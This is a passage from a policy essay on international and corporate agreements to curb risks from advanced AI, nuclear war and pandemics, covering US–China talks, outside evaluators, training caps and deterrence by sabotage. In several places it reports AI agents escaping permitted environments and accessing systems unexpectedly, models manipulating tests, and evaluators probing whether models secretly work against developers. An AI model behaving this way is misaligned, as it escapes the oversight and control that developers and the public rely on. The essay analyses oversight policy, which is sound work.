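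A large donor should probably divide the money among the fields, because the first grants in each pay for the most promising work and later ones achieve less. The gains are 0.03 points for AI and 0.0275 for nuclear security, so a slight fall in the value of further AI grants would make nuclear security the better choice for the next grant.

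## What states and laboratories would have to agree

A donor can pay for safety research or a vaccine stockpile without a rival's agreement. Limits on weapons or AI training are harder, because a government or company that accepts them alone may fall behind. By early December 2026, governments and AI companies had made several promises about AI and nuclear weapons. Most commit them to hold talks or let outsiders examine their work, and none limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

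### What Washington and Beijing have promised

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on Centrum.cz. The promise required little of either government, since neither is known to want a machine in charge of its arsenal. It has no legal force and covers only two of the nine nuclear powers. Inspectors would also struggle to check it, because a launch system that waits for a human decision may look the same from outside as one that doesn't.

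The two countries have since added promises about AI itself. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' texts side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House version uses the term "super intelligence".

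Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In November, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* was still asking whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

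Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had made a promise about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The second rule is weaker because it would let a machine make small decisions without a human.

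VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the promise. According to Centrum.cz, China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz also asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only approve the whole operation. If approving the operation is enough, an officer could keep the promise by spending a minute approving a list of a thousand targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

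Vladimir Putin joined them the same day for the three-power declaration on nuclear war. The full text, which the Greek site Newsbomb published, does not mention AI, so Russia has not joined the promise about military decisions. According to The Korea Times, Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

China gave one small sign of movement on nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. But Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks him to give up 2,000 of his own.

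The American and Chinese armed forces are doing some of the more practical work. Defence officials from the two countries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and dangerous encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves about it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

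### What the laboratories have promised

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) describes Dario Amodei's September call for slower AI development as a plan for action first inside the leading companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. Most of the progress so far has been inside the companies. Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access".

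Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started receiving such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

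Several researchers thought this was much less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the work and calls the evaluators credible, but agrees the pledge is unmet.

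A separate METR review of Anthropic shows why access matters. After studying internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also thought the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. Outsiders could not have discovered this from what Anthropic had published. But Anthropic redacted some details, which makes METR's estimate harder for others to check. Giving an evaluator access also does not oblige a company to slow down, whatever the evaluator finds.

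The White House accord covers more companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed it in September. It is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

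On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement more fully. By the end of December, the companies must announce a timetable for technical controls in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity, so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The Hugging Face incident involved this kind of access.

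These deadlines don't limit which models a company can train, and a company that missed them would break no law. Courts may be a stronger check, since California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro quotes the state's attorney general as alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

| Promise | What it requires | In writing? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
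| US and China on nuclear use, 2024 | People make the decision | Yes, in each government's account | No one |
| US and China on AI, September 2026 | Hold talks and set up an incident channel | Yes | No one |
| US and China on military AI, November 2026 | Keep people involved in decisions | No | No one |
| US, China and Russia on nuclear risk, November 2026 | Hold talks | Yes | No one |
| Embedded evaluators | Let outsiders examine models and safeguards | Yes, in company announcements | The evaluators, as far as each company allows |
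| White House accord | Set up controls, audits and board reviews | Yes | Auditors hired by the companies |

### A treaty that caps training

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a far stricter treaty, which would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Companies already exceed this ceiling; training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much computation.

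The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. One hidden group of that size is therefore not much of a threat. But fifty groups could reach the upper threshold in about five weeks if their owner found an efficient way to link them, so inspectors would have to look for people who split their chips into small groups.

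Better training methods would weaken this cap, as they would other chip controls. If the computation needed to train a given model halved every year, a run at the legal limit could produce a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 after two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restriction. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a new idea is much easier to hide than a building full of chips.

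The United States and China would govern the treaty through a council that could later admit other powers. Both countries would use their own intelligence agencies to look for cheating. At first, inspectors would also have continuous physical access to chips. Countries that cheated or stayed out could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those measures failed, members would disrupt the offending project. Each government would be responsible for its own laboratories.

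The plan has to cover the whole world to work for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause with China might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. That could still be useful if safety research moved quickly.

The treaty's proponents admit that the political will for it does not exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The United States and China are far apart on chips, which the treaty would have them track together. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips, including through data centres in other countries.

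### Agreeing when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks a pact could work between governments that don't trust each other. Wagman wants them to agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps to slow or pause when the signs appear. They would not have to agree on how fast AI should develop or what values it should have.

Signs that AI development should slow or stop might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating tests, or sharp gains in dangerous biological or hacking abilities. They might also include a sudden jump in chip use, or training methods that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing. The slowdown or halt would begin before a model could escape control, because by the time there was proof, it might be too late.

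A pact whose limits apply only if the danger seems to be growing is easier to accept than a permanent cap, because governments give up nothing until then. But the parties would need to agree on numerical thresholds for the warning signs, and each would prefer thresholds that its rival is likely to reach first. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is the kind of measurement they would need. METR could make that estimate only because Anthropic opened its records, so a pact would require similar access to Chinese companies.

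Wagman accepts that nobody can verify compliance perfectly. The aim is to make the chance of detection high enough, and the penalty large enough, that complying is the better choice. Suppose a cheat gains G if nobody notices and loses P if caught, which happens with probability d. Complying is better when dP is greater than (1 − d)G. If d is 50%, the penalty only has to be larger than the gain, but if d is 20%, it has to be more than four times the gain.

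No trade sanction could impose a loss four times as large as the gain from permanent world dominance. That is a strong reason to slow AI development early, when a company that secretly ignores the first warning sign may gain only a few months and an ordinary penalty could outweigh that gain.

Wagman also chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. It can't fine countries, but it publishes lists of those with weak controls, which makes banks wary of doing business there. Chip makers and cloud companies could put similar pressure on AI laboratories outside a pact. This would work less well against China, which is trying to replace American chips with its own.

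### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that requires no signed agreement. They argue that if one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with cyberattacks and end by bombing data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to attack. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it safer, they want governments to explain in advance what they would respond to and how, and to build data centres far from cities.

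States would rely on spies to check compliance and on sabotage to punish violations. Refusing to join would not protect a laboratory, since any project that frightened a powerful government could become a target.

The threat of sabotage may be too weak to deter anyone. If spies have a 60% chance of noticing a project in time and sabotage then has a 50% chance of stopping it, the overall chance of stopping it is only 30%. By the same rule as before, a state would hold back only if the harm from failure were more than 2.3 times the benefit of success. Repeated sabotage would raise the odds of stopping the project, but also the odds of war.

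The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak, because in the Cold War each side threatened to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Here the side that feels threatened has to attack first, on uncertain evidence, and its target may look like any other data centre. Rendall and colleagues' warnings about preventive war apply directly, especially if the target belongs to a nuclear power.

Supporters can reply that frightened governments may resort to sabotage anyway, so it is better to have rules. That is a good reason to discuss red lines, but it doesn't justify relying on sabotage as the main protection. The MIRI treaty could end in the same attacks, but its members could try inspections and sanctions first.

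### Plans for when prevention fails

Mengesha assumes that some safeguards will fail no matter what governments agree to. The register of emergency plans described earlier would begin with a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Operators of critical infrastructure would also file plans, and a public authority would check all the plans for gaps and overlaps. Some plans could stay confidential.

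Public health and nuclear safety already have standards agreed in advance. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for governments to report possible health emergencies. The IAEA has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so that officials don't have to argue about terms during one.

Hugging Face disclosed an attack in July, and OpenAI took four days to connect it with its own agents. A shared plan might have shortened that delay by requiring every company running hacking tests to check its agents as soon as it heard the news.

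Companies with good plans might receive lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power. A laboratory that filed no plan would miss out only on these rewards, unless a law required it to take part. Cloud companies could still help contain such a laboratory if their own plans included rules for when to cut off a dangerous customer.

Some conditional promises don't make people safer. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach would allow the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without them. The condition is clear and public, but one careless company could lead others to relax their safeguards.

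| Proposal | Who joins | Who checks | What happens to a cheat | What stops outside laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | US and China first, then nearly everyone | Intelligence agencies and inspectors | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | National laws, chip controls and disruption |
| Wagman's pact | US and China | Embedded evaluators might help | Penalties large enough to outweigh the gain | Possibly pressure from suppliers |
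| Deterrence by sabotage | No one has to | Spies | Cyberattacks, then possibly bombs | The same threat |
| Mengesha's register | Companies and public agencies | A public authority | Lost deposits and benefits | Little, without a law |

Governments could combine these proposals, starting with emergency plans, adding warning signs as evaluators learn to measure them, and introducing a cap if the signs get worse. Only the treaty would be likely to stop superintelligence for many years, but it would need the most agreement. Mengesha's register could begin in one country, and it would be useful even to people who think superintelligence is a fantasy.

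### What a joint package would contain

A package covering all three dangers could have six parts.

| Measure | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis channels | Yes | Yes, if they cover laboratory accidents | Yes |
| Human authority over nuclear launches | Yes | No | Yes |
| Screening of DNA orders | No | Yes | Yes, by closing one route to disaster |
| Testing models for biological misuse | No | Yes | Yes |
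| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on training | Perhaps, by calming a race | Perhaps, by slowing help for attackers | Yes |

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how the United States or China could convince the other that its AI agents had broken into the other's infrastructure by accident. A phone call would not be enough, because a government that had ordered the break-in would also call it an accident. Suppose one in ten such break-ins is deliberate. Suppose also that an innocent government can always produce convincing logs of what its agents did, while a guilty one can fake them one time in five. Seeing convincing logs would then lower the chance that the break-in was deliberate from 10% to about 2%. The two governments should therefore agree now on what evidence they would exchange.

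States would also have to agree to answer each other's calls during a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

**Human launch authority.** All nine nuclear powers would need to promise that only humans will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Russia matters most, given its vast arsenal and the partly automated retaliation system it inherited from the Soviet Union. The promise would also have to require more than a person pressing the button. A rule against launching on a computer's warning alone would protect against the kind of mistake that Stanislav Petrov avoided in 1983. Governments might refuse if they feared losing their weapons before they could confirm an attack.

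Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily. Even if companies with 90% of the market did so, an attacker could still try the other 10%, so governments would have to make screening a legal duty everywhere. This may be the easiest measure for rival states to accept, because it reveals no military secrets and makes a country safer even if others are slow to follow.

Before a model is released, governments and companies would test whether it gives dangerous help to people trying to misuse biology. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them. Governments and companies could start with the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected. Testers would have to share how they measure danger without sharing the model's dangerous answers.

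The three dangers need different deadlines for reporting incidents. A false missile warning may leave only minutes to respond, while health officials can often take a day to assess an unusual outbreak. AI companies would have to report when an agent leaves its permitted environment, even if it does no damage, because harmless escapes can show which safeguards are failing. Companies will report more honestly if reporting promptly reduces the penalty.

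**Limits on training** are the only item that directly slows the approach to superintelligence, and by far the hardest to agree on. They could also delay the medical benefits that make some people want to press ahead.

A government could accept the other five measures without believing that AI could take over the world. Trump dismisses that fear, yet his administration has already agreed to a crisis channel and, by Bessent's account, to human control of major military actions. The five measures would not stop a company from building a superintelligence that nobody could control. Someone who mainly fears misuse and accidents would therefore consider them most of a good agreement, but someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would consider them only a small part of one.

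### One agreement or several

In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue for a worldwide system for AI centred on the United Nations, because AI's risks cross borders while the rules for managing them are fragmented. They led the work for the World Internet Conference, with contributors from Chinese technology companies and from Chinese and foreign universities. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which might give smaller countries a voice, but the United States seems unlikely to join while Trump opposes "globalist regulation".

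Putting nuclear weapons and pandemics under the same body as AI would have some advantages. Negotiators could trade across subjects, so a country that gave up more on AI could get something it wanted on nuclear weapons. The body could also notice when a measure against one danger made another worse.

The main disadvantage of a joint agreement is that a quarrel over one subject could end cooperation on all of them. China and the United States held nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, but China declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States ended a similar dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The Arms Control Association reports both cases, and neither quarrel was about nuclear weapons.

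Suppose agreements on AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics each have a 5% chance of collapsing in any year, independently of the others. Each then has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years, and the chance that at least one lasts that long is 94%. If they form a single package that collapses when any part does, the package has only a 21% chance of lasting ten years. Linking the agreements could make governments less willing to walk out, because they would lose all three at once. But linking would have to cut each part's yearly chance of collapse from 5% to about 1.7% for the package to last as reliably as a single separate agreement.

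The agreements would also need different members. An agreement on launch authority needs the nine nuclear-armed governments, DNA screening needs every country with a supplier, and a short pause in AI might begin with two countries and a few companies. If a single treaty covered all three and every member had to approve each change, a dispute over Taiwan or vaccines could block a rule about missile warnings.

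Separate agreements with a few firm links between them therefore seem better than one combined agreement. Biologists should help test AI models, and nuclear officials should hear about AI incidents that could look like attacks. Negotiators could still trade concessions between subjects, as long as each agreement would continue if another failed.

### Competition law, secrecy and power

Competition law may prevent companies from slowing down together, even if they are all willing. American law forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, and good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

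A company can still slow down on its own, and separate promises to admit evaluators are much less likely to cause legal trouble than a joint promise to delay a product. Governments can also make exceptions to competition law. The Defense Production Act lets the American government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants some protection from that law. Officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. A law that limited training would be simpler and would also bind companies that had made no promise.

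Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the facts that would prove a company is keeping an agreement may also help its rivals. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's report partly by saying that explaining the speed-up might give others "a road map" to go faster. That may be true, but companies also have an interest in hiding embarrassing facts. An evaluator could see everything and publish only whether the company had kept its promise. The public would then have to trust the evaluator, and a rival government probably would not trust one from the other side.

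The evaluator METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This could help it judge them by the same standard, but a leak or a mistaken method at METR would affect both. Using several evaluators reduces that danger but gives more people access to secrets.

The most serious objection to the treaty is that it concentrates power. Two governments would run its council, and one of them is a one-party state. Inspectors would have authority over anyone with 17 or more advanced chips, which could include universities and small companies, and officials would decide which research people may do. Scher and colleagues accept that this creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think letting the race continue is riskier. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely will find these powers much harder to justify.

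Governments could limit the danger by publishing the rules, letting courts hear appeals and giving other countries seats on the council. They could also make the treaty expire unless members renewed it. But a treaty can then expire while people still need its limits, as happened with New START.
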